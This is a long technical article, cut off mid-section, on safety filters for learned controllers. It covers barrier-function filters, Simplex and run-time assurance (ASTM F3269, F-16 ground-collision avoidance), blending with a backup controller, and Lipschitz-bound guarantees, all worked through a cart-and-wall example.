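# Lightweight safety filters for learned controllers: enforcing constraints without online optimisation, and what Lipschitz bounds guarantee

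## What a safety filter does and why some avoid a solver

A safety filter sits between a controller and the machine it steers. It passes on safe commands and changes or replaces unsafe ones. The designer chooses which limits it protects, such as a distance to an obstacle, the temperature of a motor, or the flight envelope of an aircraft. Much of the recent interest in safety filters comes from machine learning. A learned policy is a controller, produced by training, that maps the machine's measured state to a command. It often performs very well but carries few guarantees about what it will do in states it has rarely encountered.

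Most safety filters find the replacement command by solving an optimisation problem at every control update. Lightweight filters avoid running an iterative solver at ordinary control steps by switching to a simple backup controller, blending two commands, evaluating a formula or looking up a stored safe action. Their guarantees often rest on a Lipschitz bound, which limits how fast a function's output can change as its input changes.

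### A cart 9 m from a wall

A cart is 9 m from a wall and rolling towards it at 9 m/s. Its state consists of its distance from the wall, d, and its speed, v. The command u is an acceleration towards the wall, between −5 m/s² (full braking) and +5 m/s². The onboard computer updates u once every sampling period, T = 0.1 s, and holds it constant in between. In this example, training rewarded quick trips, and the learned policy responds to this state by speeding up, with u = +1 m/s².

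The constraint set contains the states and commands that the designer allows, here d ≥ 0 and u between −5 and +5. A filter that only checked whether the current state was in this set would act too late. Braking at rate b from speed v takes a distance of v²/(2b), which for the cart at 9 m/s is 81/10 = 8.1 m. If the cart is 8 m from the wall at that speed, its state is allowed, but it will hit the wall at 1 m/s even with the brakes fully on. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) gives the example of a drone flying towards an obstacle too fast to avoid it. *From Learning to Safety* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes this delay between the bad command and the violation as the central difficulty of the field.

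The cart at 9 m has 0.9 m to spare. If the computer applies the policy's +1 m/s² for one sampling period, the cart ends up 8.095 m from the wall at 9.1 m/s and needs 8.281 m to stop, so it can no longer avoid hitting the wall. The filter therefore has to act now, while the cart can still stop in time.

What the filter needs is a smaller set than the constraint set. An invariant set is a set of allowed states from which some allowed command always keeps the system inside the set. For the cart moving towards the wall, the function

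h = d − v²/(2b)

gives the distance left over after a full stop, and the states with h ≥ 0 form an invariant set. The proof is short. Under full braking the cart uses up distance exactly as fast as its stopping distance shrinks, so h stays constant, and a cart that starts with h ≥ 0 keeps it.

This set is also the largest possible one, since no control can keep the system safe from a state with h < 0. For few machines is the largest set this easy to find. Hsu and colleagues point out that finding *some* invariant set is usually easy, since a robot that never moves is safe, but finding one large enough for useful work is hard.

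### The filter as an optimisation

Given an invariant set, the standard filter picks the allowed command closest to the policy's, on condition that the next state stays in the set:

minimise (u − u_policy)² subject to −5 ≤ u ≤ 5 and h(next state) ≥ 0.

For the cart, h after one sampling period is −0.185u − 0.001u², which is negative for any positive command and zero for u = 0. The filter therefore replaces +1 with 0. The cart coasts for a tenth of a second, then must brake fully until it stops right at the wall. Hsu and colleagues call such a filter "least-restrictive" because it overrides only the commands that would immediately take the system out of the largest safe set.

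In *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues define an ideal filter that minimises the total deviation from the desired commands over all future time. Nobody can run it in practice, mainly because the policy's future commands are unknown. In a simulation of an inverted pendulum, they supplied those commands in advance, and the ideal filter overrode the input briefly at the start and let everything through after 1.8 s. The practical filters, which used only the present command or those a short time ahead, had to keep correcting an input that pushed against the limits for six seconds.

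Waiting until the last moment makes for abrupt commands, and barrier functions are a way to start earlier. A barrier function (in full, control barrier function) is a function h of the state that is non-negative on the safe set and whose rate of fall the filter limits:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

α is a positive number that the designer chooses, though the general theory allows any suitable increasing function of h in place of αh. The inequality lets h fall quickly far from the edge of the safe set but not at all at the edge. For the cart, dh/dt = −v(1 + u/b), so the inequality becomes u ≤ b(αh/v − 1), which in the present state is u ≤ 0.5α − 5. With α = 1 per second, the filter immediately brakes at 4.5 m/s². With α = 5 per second, it brakes at 2.5 m/s² and leaves more of the braking for later.

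The inequality has a convenient property. For any machine whose state x changes at a rate f(x) + g(x)u, a form that engineers call control-affine, dh/dt is linear in the command. A linear constraint and a quadratic cost together make a quadratic program (QP):

minimise ½‖u − u_policy‖² subject to ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −αh(x), with u allowed.

The cart's QP is trivial to solve, since the answer with α = 5 is the smaller of +1 and −2.5. More complex systems can have many more constraints. In *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation*, Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues (2025) simulate three quadrotors among 16 obstacles, and their filter must satisfy 54 barrier inequalities and 18 limits on the commands at every update.

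Two other families of safety filter are useful for comparison. At every update, a predictive filter searches for a sequence of commands that starts as close as possible to the policy's command and brings the system into a known invariant set within a fixed horizon. A reachability-based filter computes in advance, usually on a grid, the set of states from which failure can be avoided, and overrides the policy at the edge of that set.

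### Reasons to avoid the solver

Suppose the cart's computer runs a QP solver that takes 0.12 s on this update. Meanwhile, the cart continues with the last command it received. If that was the policy's +1, the solver's answer arrives too late, because the cart can no longer be saved after 0.1 s. *EIQP* (Wu, Xiao and Braatz, 2025) describes the general case, in which a system without a result on time runs open-loop, meaning without feedback.

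A typical solver repeats a calculation until the error falls below a tolerance, and the number of repetitions depends on the problem's data. Active-set methods, a common type, are fast on small problems in practice but can need exponentially many iterations in the worst case. Nearly every solver lets users cap the number of iterations, but Wu and colleagues call relying on this cap a "cheating" approach, because a solver that stops there returns a result on time with no assurance of its quality. They add that a controller tends to need more iterations during a sudden disturbance.

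A solver can also fail to return an answer. Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha (2026), in *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, stress that this can happen either because no allowed command satisfies the constraint, as when the brakes are too weak, or because numerical errors kept the solver from finding a command that does. The two cases call for different responses, but general-purpose solvers do not reliably distinguish them. Even a returned answer may be wrong near the edge of the safe set, where rounding can make a violated constraint look satisfied.

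Mestres and colleagues note that a QP solver in a flight-control loop must be certified across all possible flight scenarios, which is demanding. *Credible Autocoding of Convex Optimization Algorithms* (2014), written with the aviation software document DO-178C in mind, treated predictable behaviour and a bound on worst-case computing time as basic criteria for such code. Fast average timings do not meet that standard. *Microsecond-Class Powered-Descent Optimization via Exact Condensation and Strong Convex Regularization* (2026), which concerns rocket landing, states that measurements on a desktop machine are not a certificate and that flight use would require, among other things, measurements on the target processor, control of interrupts and a qualified compiler.

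All this assumes that the problem is a QP, which is the easier case. If the dynamics are not control-affine, the filter has to solve a non-convex problem, and a firm bound on execution time is hard to establish. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) raises this objection to barrier-function filters.

Obstacles with corners also require the filter to make discrete choices. To stay clear of a rectangle, a robot must be beyond at least one of its four sides, and the filter must choose which. *Probabilistic Safety under Arbitrary Disturbance Distributions using Piecewise-Affine Control Barrier Functions* (Teuwen, Schuurmans and Patrinos, 2025) represents these choices as yes-or-no variables, which turns the QP into a mixed-integer program. Five rectangles give 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations of sides. The paper's method replaces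 the full problem with a short series of small QPs, starting with the most promising combination, but worst-case computation still grows exponentially with the number of obstacles.

The last reason to avoid a solver is the computation it adds to training. Reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trial and error, usually runs in simulation, with thousands of copies of the environment side by side on a graphics processor. A filter that protects the policy during training must run in each copy at each step. Mestres and colleagues trained with 4,096 copies, which meant 4,096 QPs per simulated step. *CBF-RL* (2025) avoids the need for a solver by using a single linear constraint, for which a closed formula gives the QP's exact solution.

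The case for avoiding a solver is weaker than it used to be for small convex QPs. Wu and colleagues built a solver whose iteration count depends only on the size of the problem and the tolerance. Their formula gives 122 iterations for every problem of size 10 with a tolerance of one in a million. Common heuristic solvers are likely to need fifty or fewer, but an engineer can plan around a fixed count.

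For linear predictive control with certain active-set solvers, *Exact Worst-Case Execution-Time Analysis for Implicit Model Predictive Control* (2023) derives a finite set of problems that covers the execution time of every problem the controller could meet. Engineers then need to time only those problems on the real hardware. Autenrieb and colleagues solve the QP with one barrier constraint in a bounded number of steps, with at most 2n events for n actuators. They claim a bound only on the algorithm's work, not on processor time.

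So the claim that solvers cannot meet deadlines is too strong. The objections to solvers that hold up best concern non-convex and mixed-integer problems, mass simulation, and the effort of certifying complicated code when simple code would do. None of these techniques, with or without a solver, can produce a safe command if none exists.

### Where the work goes instead

He and colleagues divide the design of a filter into an offline phase, in which the designer computes a certificate of which states are safe, and an online phase, in which the filter uses the certificate to correct commands. A lightweight filter needs little computation online, but often needs a lot offline.

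The pendulum comparison by Wabersich and colleagues shows the trade-off between offline and online computation. Their reachability-based filter took about a minute on a laptop to fill a grid of 101 by 201 states, after which each decision was quick. Their predictive filter needed no such grid, but its online computation was several orders of magnitude larger. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) likewise describes predictive filters in general as needing more computation online and less offline. The barrier-function filter in the pendulum study needed little online computation and used a formula derived by hand, but its safe set was notably smaller than the one computed on the grid.

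The one-minute figure is for the pendulum, which has only two state variables. The quadrotor model in the study by Mestres and colleagues has twelve, and a grid with 100 points along each would hold 10²⁴ states. Because grids grow so quickly with the number of variables, much research goes into approximate certificates, which introduce errors that researchers then have to bound.

The optimisation can also be done during training. Kostelac, Wang and Jamshidnejad (2025), in *MPC-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning and Lipschitz-Based Filtering for Structured Nonlinear Systems*, use a predictive optimiser during training to establish which actions are safe, then deploy only the learned policy with a light filter. To avoid the "substantial and unpredictable computational load" of predictive filters, *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a network with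 the structure of a QP solver to replace them. Both approaches do the optimisation beforehand, for the dynamics and limits assumed at the time. If those change, the stored result stays the same, whereas an online solver can at least use a new model at the next update.

### Lipschitz constants

A filter that relies on stored results or on occasional checks has to say something about states and moments that nobody checked. Lipschitz constants make this possible. A function F has Lipschitz constant L if

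|F(x) − F(y)| ≤ L·|x − y|

for all x and y in the region of interest. In words, the output changes by at most L times the change in the input.

The cart's stopping distance, v²/10, is a simple example. Between 8 and 9 m/s it grows from 6.4 to 8.1 m, a change of 1.7 m for 1 m/s. Its slope is v/5, so for speeds up to 10 m/s the Lipschitz constant is L = 2 metres per m/s. If the speedometer is off by 0.1 m/s, the computed stopping distance is off by at most 0.2 m. Without a limit on speed, the slope grows indefinitely and no finite L exists. The guarantee still holds if L is overestimated, though the filter becomes more cautious, but it fails if L is underestimated. We can find L for the cart with calculus, but finding even a decent upper bound for a neural network takes work.

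Papers on safety filters use the phrase for at least four different functions, and it pays to keep them apart.

- The constant of the **dynamics** limits how far the next state moves when the present state or the command changes. For the cart, 1 m/s² more in the command changes the next speed by 0.1 m/s and the next distance by 0.005 m.
- The constant of the **policy** limits how much the command changes when the state does. A policy that changes its output by 0.3 m/s² when the speed changes by 0.1 m/s has a constant of at least 3.
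- The constant of the **barrier function** limits how fast the safety value h varies from state to state. If one counts a metre and a metre per second as equal units (a choice the designer has to make), the cart's h has a constant of √5, about 2.24, for speeds up to 10 m/s.
- The constant of the **filter** limits how much the final, corrected command changes with the state. For the barrier-function filter with α = 5 it is about 6 near the cart's present state. A filter that switches from +1 to −5 at the edge of the safe set has no finite constant at all, because the command jumps by 6 m/s² over an arbitrarily small change of state.

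These numbers have three uses. The first is to extend a safety check from one state to its neighbours. Suppose a check shows that full braking from the cart's present state leaves h = 0.9 at the next update. The constant of the barrier function times that of the dynamics is 2.24 × 1.05 ≈ 2.35, so full braking from any state within 0.9/2.35 ≈ 0.38 of the checked one also leaves h non-negative. Each check therefore covers a small disc of states, and enough discs can cover a working region. The filter by Kostelac and colleagues relies on this idea when it interpolates between certified safe actions.

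The second job is to cover the time between updates. The filter checks the barrier inequality only at the start of each 0.1 s sampling period, and the cart then keeps the same command until the next check. With α = 12, the policy's +1 command just satisfies the inequality, so the filter lets it through, and one period later the cart can no longer stop before the wall. A standard remedy, which appears in *Time-Invariant Control Barrier Functions for Bounded STL Safety* (2026), is to require h to be at least the product of the barrier function's Lipschitz constant, the state's fastest possible rate of change and the sampling period. For the cart, with speeds up to 10 m/s, this margin is 2.24 × 11.2 × 0.1 = 2.5 m, whereas the policy's command would have reduced h by 1.09 m. The bound is safe but crude, and it would have made the cart brake well before it came within 9 m of the wall.

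The third is to size the safety margin, the distance the filter keeps from the edge of the safe set to absorb errors. If the sensors can be off by up to 0.1 in the combined units above, the computed h can be off by up to 0.22 m, so a filter that requires a computed h of at least 0.22 m is protected against that error. The cart's 0.9 m meets this requirement.

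## Switching to a backup controller, or blending with it

The simplest lightweight filter switches between the learned policy and a backup controller, a simple controller known to keep the system inside the invariant set. At every update, the filter predicts the state one sampling period ahead under the learned policy's command. If the predicted state lies in the set, the filter passes the command on. Otherwise it uses the backup controller's command.

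The cart's backup controller is full braking. The policy's +1 m/s² would make h = −0.186 m at the next state, so the filter applies −5 m/s² instead. A tenth of a second later, the cart is 8.125 m from the wall and moving at 8.5 m/s, and h is still 0.9 m.

The safety proof is by induction. Suppose the current state is in the invariant set. If the filter accepts the policy's command, it has checked that the next state is also in the set. If it rejects the command, the backup controller keeps the state in the set. Either way, the next update starts from a state in the set. The proof doesn't depend on how the policy works, so engineers can retrain or replace the policy without redoing the proof. The proof holds only if the filter predicts the next state correctly, so filters for real machines add a margin for prediction errors.

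The drawback is that the filter either accepts a command in full or rejects it. If the policy keeps outputting +1, the filter brakes fully for four sampling periods, until the cart has slowed to 7 m/s. It then accepts +1 for one period, which uses up all but 5 cm of the spare distance, and brakes fully for the next fourteen. After 1.9 s the cart is moving at 0.1 m/s, 5.5 cm from the wall. The filter that picks the closest safe command would have brought it to a stop at the wall in the same time. Switching therefore adds almost no travel time for this cart, but it makes the acceleration jump back and forth by 6 m/s².

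Designers can reduce the switching back and forth by requiring some spare distance before control returns to the policy. If they require too much, though, the policy may never regain control. With a 1 m requirement, the cart would brake to a stop 0.9 m short of the wall, because full braking leaves h unchanged at 0.9 m.

The one-step check needs an invariant set that the computer can test quickly. The cart's set has a formula, but for many machines nobody has found one. In that case, the filter can simulate the backup controller instead. The computer simulates the policy's command for one period and the backup controller from then on, and accepts the command only if the whole simulated run respects the constraints. The survey *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) calls this method model predictive shielding. For the cart, the simulated run consists of one period at +1 followed by about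 eighteen periods of full braking, and it ends 0.186 m behind the wall.

Simulating the backup controller takes more computation than evaluating h once, but the amount is predictable if the number of steps is fixed. The simulation must end in a set of states where the system can safely remain indefinitely, such as a standstill. This set can be small and simple because the simulation extends the protected region to every state from which the backup controller reaches it.

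The survey treats shielding as related to the predictive filter, except that shielding tests a single command sequence instead of searching over many. If a car's backup controller can brake but not steer, the filter will reject commands that a swerve could have made safe. How much the filter restricts the policy therefore depends heavily on how good the backup controller is.

### From Simplex to run-time assurance

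Switching to a backup controller predates the current interest in learned policies. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the idea to a 1998 paper by Seto and others, which proposed the name Simplex architecture, and a 2001 paper by Sha, which used it in an aerospace setting. Sha's slogan was "simplicity to control complexity". A high-performance controller runs the system, and a simple one that engineers can verify is ready to take over if the first endangers it.

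The Simplex architecture was originally intended for trying out new controllers on critical systems and updating control software while the system was running. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) applies the same three parts to deep learning: an untrusted controller, a safe controller and a monitor that decides between them. It notes that each system needs a new switching rule for the monitor. Designing this rule is the hard part, because the architecture does not specify how to find the invariant set.

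The backup controller need not be able to do the same job as the learned one. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this asymmetry fundamental to Simplex. The cart's learned policy may be able to cross a warehouse quickly, while full braking can only stop the cart. Because the backup does less, it is simple enough to verify. A backup built on a different principle is also less likely to fail in the same situation as the learned controller. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out that running several copies of a learned component gives little protection against design faults, since the copies tend to fail together.

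In 2013 Clark and others at the US Air Force Research Laboratory named the wider idea run-time assurance. Aviation authorities normally ask for evidence, produced during development, that each piece of software will work as intended. Developers may be unable to produce this evidence for a neural network, and a manufacturer may not have the source code of an off-the-shelf part. With run-time assurance, developers can still use such components if they certify the parts of the system that constrain the components' behaviour.

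The standards body ASTM made this a standard practice, F3269, in 2017. The second edition, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), calls the untrusted component the complex function and the backup controller the recovery function. A safety monitor decides when to switch between them, and a switch carries out the decision. An input manager checks the incoming data first, partly by comparing independently measured quantities. For the cart, it could compare the speedometer reading with the rate at which the measured distance shrinks.

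The standard distinguishes the safety limit from the threshold that triggers the switch. For the cart, the limit is the wall, d = 0, and the trigger is a predicted h below zero. If the cart hits the wall, that is a failure of the run-time assurance system under the standard, however bad the policy's command was. Nagarajan and colleagues, several of whom worked on the second edition, explain that the monitor, the switch and the recovery function need the same assurance level that the policy would have needed without them. This still saves work, because there is less code to certify and it is simpler.

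At every operating point where the complex function may act, there must also be a monitor that can detect trouble and a recovery function that can deal with it. Designers have to close any gap in this coverage or forbid operation there. Suppose the cart's distance sensor only detects walls within 9 m. At speeds above about 9.5 m/s, the cart needs more than 9 m to stop, so the monitor would detect the wall too late even if the brakes worked perfectly. The designer could fit a longer-range sensor or cap the speed.

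Nagarajan and colleagues write that the working group left the implementation of these parts outside the scope of the standard. An applicant who follows F3269 therefore still needs an invariant set, or some other argument that the recovery function will always be triggered in time. The standard does let applicants upgrade the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval, which is a big advantage for a learned policy that engineers expect to retrain often. ASTM's worked examples include a machine-learning autopilot, a neural-network flight controller and a ground-collision avoidance system.

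### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

The best-known fielded system of this kind is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16. It backs up a human pilot rather than a learned policy, but F3269 also allows a human to take the role of the complex function.

Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they have lost consciousness under high acceleration, become disoriented or fixated on a target. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* reports 34 such F-16 accidents in the US Air Force between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths.

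The decision rule resembles the simulated check described above. A programme official told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the system uses the aircraft's position to build a profile of the highest terrain ahead and continuously calculates a recovery trajectory. If that trajectory would hit the terrain profile, the system takes over and flies the recovery. It acts at the last instant, which matters because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose and would not tolerate frequent interruptions.

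According to Air Combat Command, the Air Force had evaluated 103 flights and recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure by the time testing ended in 2010. This strong record does not prove that failures are extremely rare. Even if the trials were independent and representative of service, zero failures in 1,670 recoveries would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to about 1 in 560.

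The system entered service on Block 40/50 F-16s in 2014, and the F-35 received it in 2019. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology* gives the official count as 10 aircraft and 11 pilots saved, with the latest confirmed save in July 2020. Taiwan plans to have the system on all its F-16Vs before the end of 2028, according to Taipei Times' *F-16 collision avoidance upgrade to begin in July* (2026). *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (Teichmann, 2026) describes work to expand and upgrade the American version.

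This is good evidence that a last-moment switch can work for years on a fast, complicated machine, but it applies only partly to learned policies. A pilot who has passed out or lost sight of the ground is not working against the system, and most flights never come near the trigger. A policy trained to finish quickly may push against the boundary on every trip, as the cart's does, and so test the filter far more often. The Air Force may soon have more direct experience, since Stassis (2026), in *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s*, reports that tests have begun on F-16s modified so that AI agents can fly them.

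### Blending the two commands

The switch wastes some of the policy's command. For the cart, +1 m/s² is unsafe but 0 is safe, and there is no reason to go all the way to −5. He, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Safe Learning-based Control of Piecewise Affine Systems*, keep the backup controller but let the filter choose any point on the straight line between the two commands. If u_b is the backup's command and u_p the policy's, the filter applies

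u = u_b + λ(u_p − u_b)

with the largest λ between 0 and 1 that keeps the next state in the invariant set. With λ = 1 the policy gets its way, and with λ = 0 the backup controller takes over completely.

Finding the largest λ is still an optimisation problem, but one with a single unknown, and for suitable systems a formula solves it. The method applies to piecewise affine systems. Their state space divides into regions, and within each region the next state is Ax + Bu + f, where x is the present state and A, B and f are fixed for that region. Engineers often use such models to approximate nonlinear machines. Once the filter knows the present region, a straight line of commands produces a straight line of next states. It starts at the state that the backup's command would lead to,

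x_b = Ax + Bu_b + f,

and ends at the one that the policy's command would lead to. The filter only has to work out where this line leaves the invariant set.

Suppose the set is a single polyhedron, a region with flat sides. Each side j gives one inequality, H_j y ≤ k_j, which every state y in the set satisfies. Putting the next state into this inequality gives

b_j λ ≤ c_j, with b_j = H_j B(u_p − u_b) and c_j = k_j − H_j x_b.

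Here c_j is the room left before side j under the backup's command, and b_j is the amount of that room that a full change to the policy's command would use up. The backup controller keeps the system in the set, so c_j is never negative. If b_j is zero or negative, the line does not approach side j, and λ can be as large as it likes. Otherwise λ can be at most c_j/b_j. The answer is therefore

λ = min(1, the smallest c_j/b_j among the sides with b_j > 0).

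Limits on the command itself add inequalities of the same form. The computer does one division per side and keeps the smallest result.

The cart's invariant set has a curved edge, d = v²/10, so it needs a small change before this formula applies. Take the points of the curve at 0, 0.5, 1 m/s and so on, and join them with straight lines. These lie on the safe side of the curve. Full braking removes exactly 0.5 m/s per sampling period, which moves the cart from one straight piece to the corresponding place on the next, so the new set is invariant as well. (In the last period the backup controller brakes only as hard as it needs to stop.)

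Between 8.5 and 9 m/s, the side of the set is d ≥ 1.75v − 7.65. Full braking would take the cart to 8.125 m and 8.5 m/s, where the minimum distance is 7.225 m, so the margin is c = 0.9. Changing the command from −5 to +1 would add 0.6 m/s and subtract 0.03 m, reducing the margin by b = 1.75 × 0.6 + 0.03 = 1.08. The ratio is 0.9/1.08 = 5/6. The side between 9 and 9.5 m/s also gives 5/6, and all the others allow a larger change. The command is therefore −5 + (5/6) × 6 = 0.

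The cart coasts for one period, as it did under the optimisation-based filter, and reaches the edge of the set. From then on, c = 0 for the side the cart touches, so λ = 0 and the filter brakes fully. Blending only delays the abrupt braking by one period.

Ellipsoids work too. A curved side turns the inequality into aλ² + bλ ≤ c with a > 0, and the largest allowed λ comes from the school formula for quadratic equations:

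λ = (−b + √(b² + 4ac)) / (2a).

The cart's original parabola gives an inequality of this form, with a = 0.036, b = 1.05 and c = 0.9. The square root is 1.11, and λ is again 0.06/0.072 = 5/6.

Large invariant sets for piecewise affine systems are often unions of many polyhedra and ellipsoids. A conventional filter has to solve a mixed-integer program to choose which piece the next state should lie in, just as it did to choose a side of each rectangular obstacle. The line search instead finds the largest λ for each piece and then takes the largest of these, subject to the command limits. Because the line may start outside a piece and enter it only later, the formula has to check that its candidate point lies inside the piece. He and colleagues build in this check with a step function and prove that the result is the largest safe λ on the line. Their idea came from RAYEN, a neural-network method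 by Tordesillas, How and Hutter that enforces convex constraints in a similar way but cannot handle such unions.

The formula's drawback is that it can only produce commands on the line between the policy's command and the backup's. This hardly matters for the cart, which has a single command. But suppose the cart could also accelerate sideways, parallel to the wall, and the policy outputs 2 m/s² in that direction while the backup outputs 0. With λ = 5/6, the sideways command falls to 1.67 m/s². In the next period λ is 0 and the sideways command disappears, although moving sideways has no effect on the distance to the wall. A filter that picks the closest safe command would have left the sideways command at 2 m/s² throughout. A backup controller that steers sensibly would reduce this loss.

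### The bicycle-model test

He and colleagues tested the filter in simulation on a bicycle model, a standard simplified car model that treats the two wheels on each axle as one. The state consists of the sideways speed and the yaw rate (how fast the car turns about its vertical axis), and the command is the steering angle. They approximated the tyre forces with straight pieces, which gives a system with nine regions, and used a sampling period of 50 ms. The allowed states form a non-convex set, the union of a square and a slightly bulging disc.

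They first computed an invariant ellipse with a conventional method. It covers only about an eighth of the allowed area, so a filter based on it would intervene far too often. To find a larger set, they took a 100-by-100 grid of points in the state space and solved a mixed-integer problem for each, checking whether some sequence of seven commands could bring the state into the ellipse without breaking a constraint. They then fitted a union of ellipses and parallelograms to the results, much as one trains a classifier. A version with ten ellipses classified 96.51% of test points correctly after 29 seconds of training. Finally, they trained a small neural network as the backup controller, to keep the system inside the fitted set.

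The filter was tested on two learned policies, one that imitated a predictive controller and one that came from approximate dynamic programming, a relative of reinforcement learning. Without a filter, the first stayed within the constraints in only 19.53% of the runs and the second in 15.62%. The following results show the share of safe runs and the average time per step for the imitating policy. Those for the other policy are almost the same.

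| Fitted set | Line search | Mixed-integer solver | Nonlinear solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 ellipses | 100%, 0.209 ms | 100%, 84.5 ms | 100%, 8.61 ms |
| 15 ellipses, 15 parallelograms | 100%, 0.339 ms | 100%, 64.7 ms | 96.88%, 8.71 ms |
| 5 ellipses, 5 parallelograms | 97.66%, 0.177 ms | 97.66%, 44.2 ms | 90.62%, 8.53 ms |

With the set of 30 ellipses, the line search was about 400 times as fast as the mixed-integer solver and 40 times as fast as the nonlinear one. The mixed-integer solver took 84.5 ms on average, longer than the 50 ms between updates, so it could not run this controller in real time on the computer used. The nonlinear solver would usually be fast enough. These figures are averages from MATLAB on an ordinary processor, not worst-case bounds. He and colleagues say that the speed advantage is typical in practice but that they cannot prove it.

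The nonlinear solver was also less safe on two of the three sets. It treats the problem as smooth, although the fitted sets have corners, and it can stop at a poor solution. Its total penalty for straying from straight driving and for steering was 13.07 on the middle set, compared with 4.808 for the line search.

Searching only along the line between the backup's command and the policy's did not measurably worsen performance in this test. With 30 ellipses, the line search and the mixed-integer solver had the same total cost of 4.798, and on the other two sets the line search did slightly better. This is possible because the closest safe command at each moment need not give the best trip overall. However, the bicycle model has only one command, so the line already contains most of the useful choices. The test therefore does not show how much performance the filter would lose on a machine with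 several actuators.

### Why 97.66% and not 100%

The proof guarantees safety in every run, but with the coarsest set some runs violated a constraint. (All the percentages are consistent with a total of 128 runs, which would mean three failures.) The line search did not cause these failures, since the mixed-integer solver, which searches over every allowed command, had exactly the same failure rate.

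The proof assumes an invariant set and a backup controller that keeps the system inside it. The classifier's fitted set resembles an invariant set at the sampled points, but He and colleagues state that their method cannot guarantee its invariance. If the fitted set includes a state from which no allowed command keeps the system inside the set, the filter has no safe command to apply, even at λ = 0. A coarser set fits the true boundary less well and includes more such states.

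Nobody showed that the finer sets are invariant either, so their 100% is an encouraging test result but not a proven guarantee. He and colleagues had already tightened the state constraints by 5% when they trained the set and the backup controller, but this was not enough to fix the coarse set. The policy trained with the filter in the loop did reach 100% even with the coarse set, probably because it visited the doubtful states less often.

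The method also assumes that the piecewise affine model is exact and that no disturbance acts on the system. Neither assumption holds for a real car. Its tyres, for example, follow the model's straight-line pieces only approximately. The filter has a margin for such errors only if the designer builds one into the set.

### What has followed

*Learning-Based Control Under Constraints*, He's doctoral thesis (2026), includes a chapter on the line search with the same assumptions and results. In the conclusions, He is more sceptical about learned sets and finds that tightening the constraints is not enough to guarantee safety when the invariant set is learned. The set also needs to be robust to approximation errors, or contractive, which means that the backup controller can always move the state further inside.

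For the cart, full braking holds h constant, so a cart at the edge of the set stays there, and the smallest error can push it out. Suppose instead that the designer computes the set for brakes of 4 m/s² while the real ones reach 5 m/s². The spare distance is then d − v²/8, and full braking at a speed of 9 m/s increases it at a rate of 2.25 m per second. If a small error puts the cart slightly outside the set, full braking soon brings it back. However, the set is smaller, and the cart in its present state, 9 m from the wall, would already be outside it.

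Another chapter of the thesis enlarges the safe set by predicting the system's motion over several steps under a given backup controller, as model predictive shielding does, and combines this with barrier functions. For piecewise affine systems the resulting filter is a mixed-integer quadratic program, so He adds an explicit approximation to cut the computing time.

For general nonlinear systems, he again solves an optimisation problem at every update, but designs the barrier function so that the problem is small and convex. In a simulated vehicle test with obstacles, this filter took between 2.2 and 2.6 ms per step. It raised the share of safe runs from 58% to 100% for one policy that ignored safety and from 71% to 96% for another, so the learned certificate did not keep every run safe. He describes the work on piecewise affine systems as a trade-off between safety guarantees and online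 efficiency.

Other work keeps the plain switch and improves the backup side. The learned policy's freedom depends on the certified region of attraction, the set of states from which the backup controller is known to bring the system back to its target. A single cautious region for every context makes the filter intervene too often. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* instead uses several candidate backup controllers and constructs their regions at run time to suit the current context. It can also switch safely between backup controllers during a recovery. In path-tracking tests, the method kept the system safe under injected faults and protected a policy trained by behavioural cloning (imitating recorded examples).

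Another way to reduce unnecessary interventions is to let the two controllers exchange information. In the original Simplex architecture, the untrusted controller receives no information from the safe one. Neural Simplex, as *Synergistic Simplex* describes it, passes limited information from the safe controller to the complex one so that the complex controller triggers fewer fallbacks. *Synergistic Simplex* itself moves the cooperation to perception, where a learned component and a verifiable one both interpret the sensor data. This addresses perception errors, which better switching or blending cannot fix. If perception wrongly places the wall 12 m away, the filter will calculate h = 3.9 m and let the cart accelerate, even if the cart's brakes have been carefully verified.

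## Formulas that replace the barrier-function optimisation

Blending keeps the command on the line between the policy's command and the backup's, so it can change parts of the command that don't affect safety. The barrier-function filter picks the command closest to the policy's that satisfies the barrier inequality, and it needs no backup controller. With a single inequality and no limits on the command, a short formula gives the exact solution of the filter's QP.

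### One inequality

For a control-affine system, collecting the terms that multiply u turns the barrier inequality ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −αh(x) into

a·u ≤ c, with a = −g(x)ᵀ∇h(x) and c = ∇h(x)·f(x) + αh(x).

Once the computer has measured the state, c is a number and a is a list with one number per actuator. The commands that satisfy the inequality form a half-space, meaning all the points on one side of a flat boundary (a straight line if there are two actuators). The vector a is perpendicular to the boundary and points towards the unsafe side.

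If the policy's command u_p is on the safe side, the filter passes it on. Otherwise the closest safe command lies straight across the boundary, in the direction of −a, since moving along the boundary would only add distance. Subtracting λa from the command lowers a·u by λ‖a‖², and the amount to remove is a·u_p − c. The filtered command is therefore

u = u_p − λa, with λ = max(0, (a·u_p − c)/‖a‖²).

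The number λ is the multiplier of the constraint. *Safe Navigation under Uncertain Obstacle Dynamics using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) derives a formula of this form from the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, equations and inequalities that identify the solution of a convex problem such as this one.

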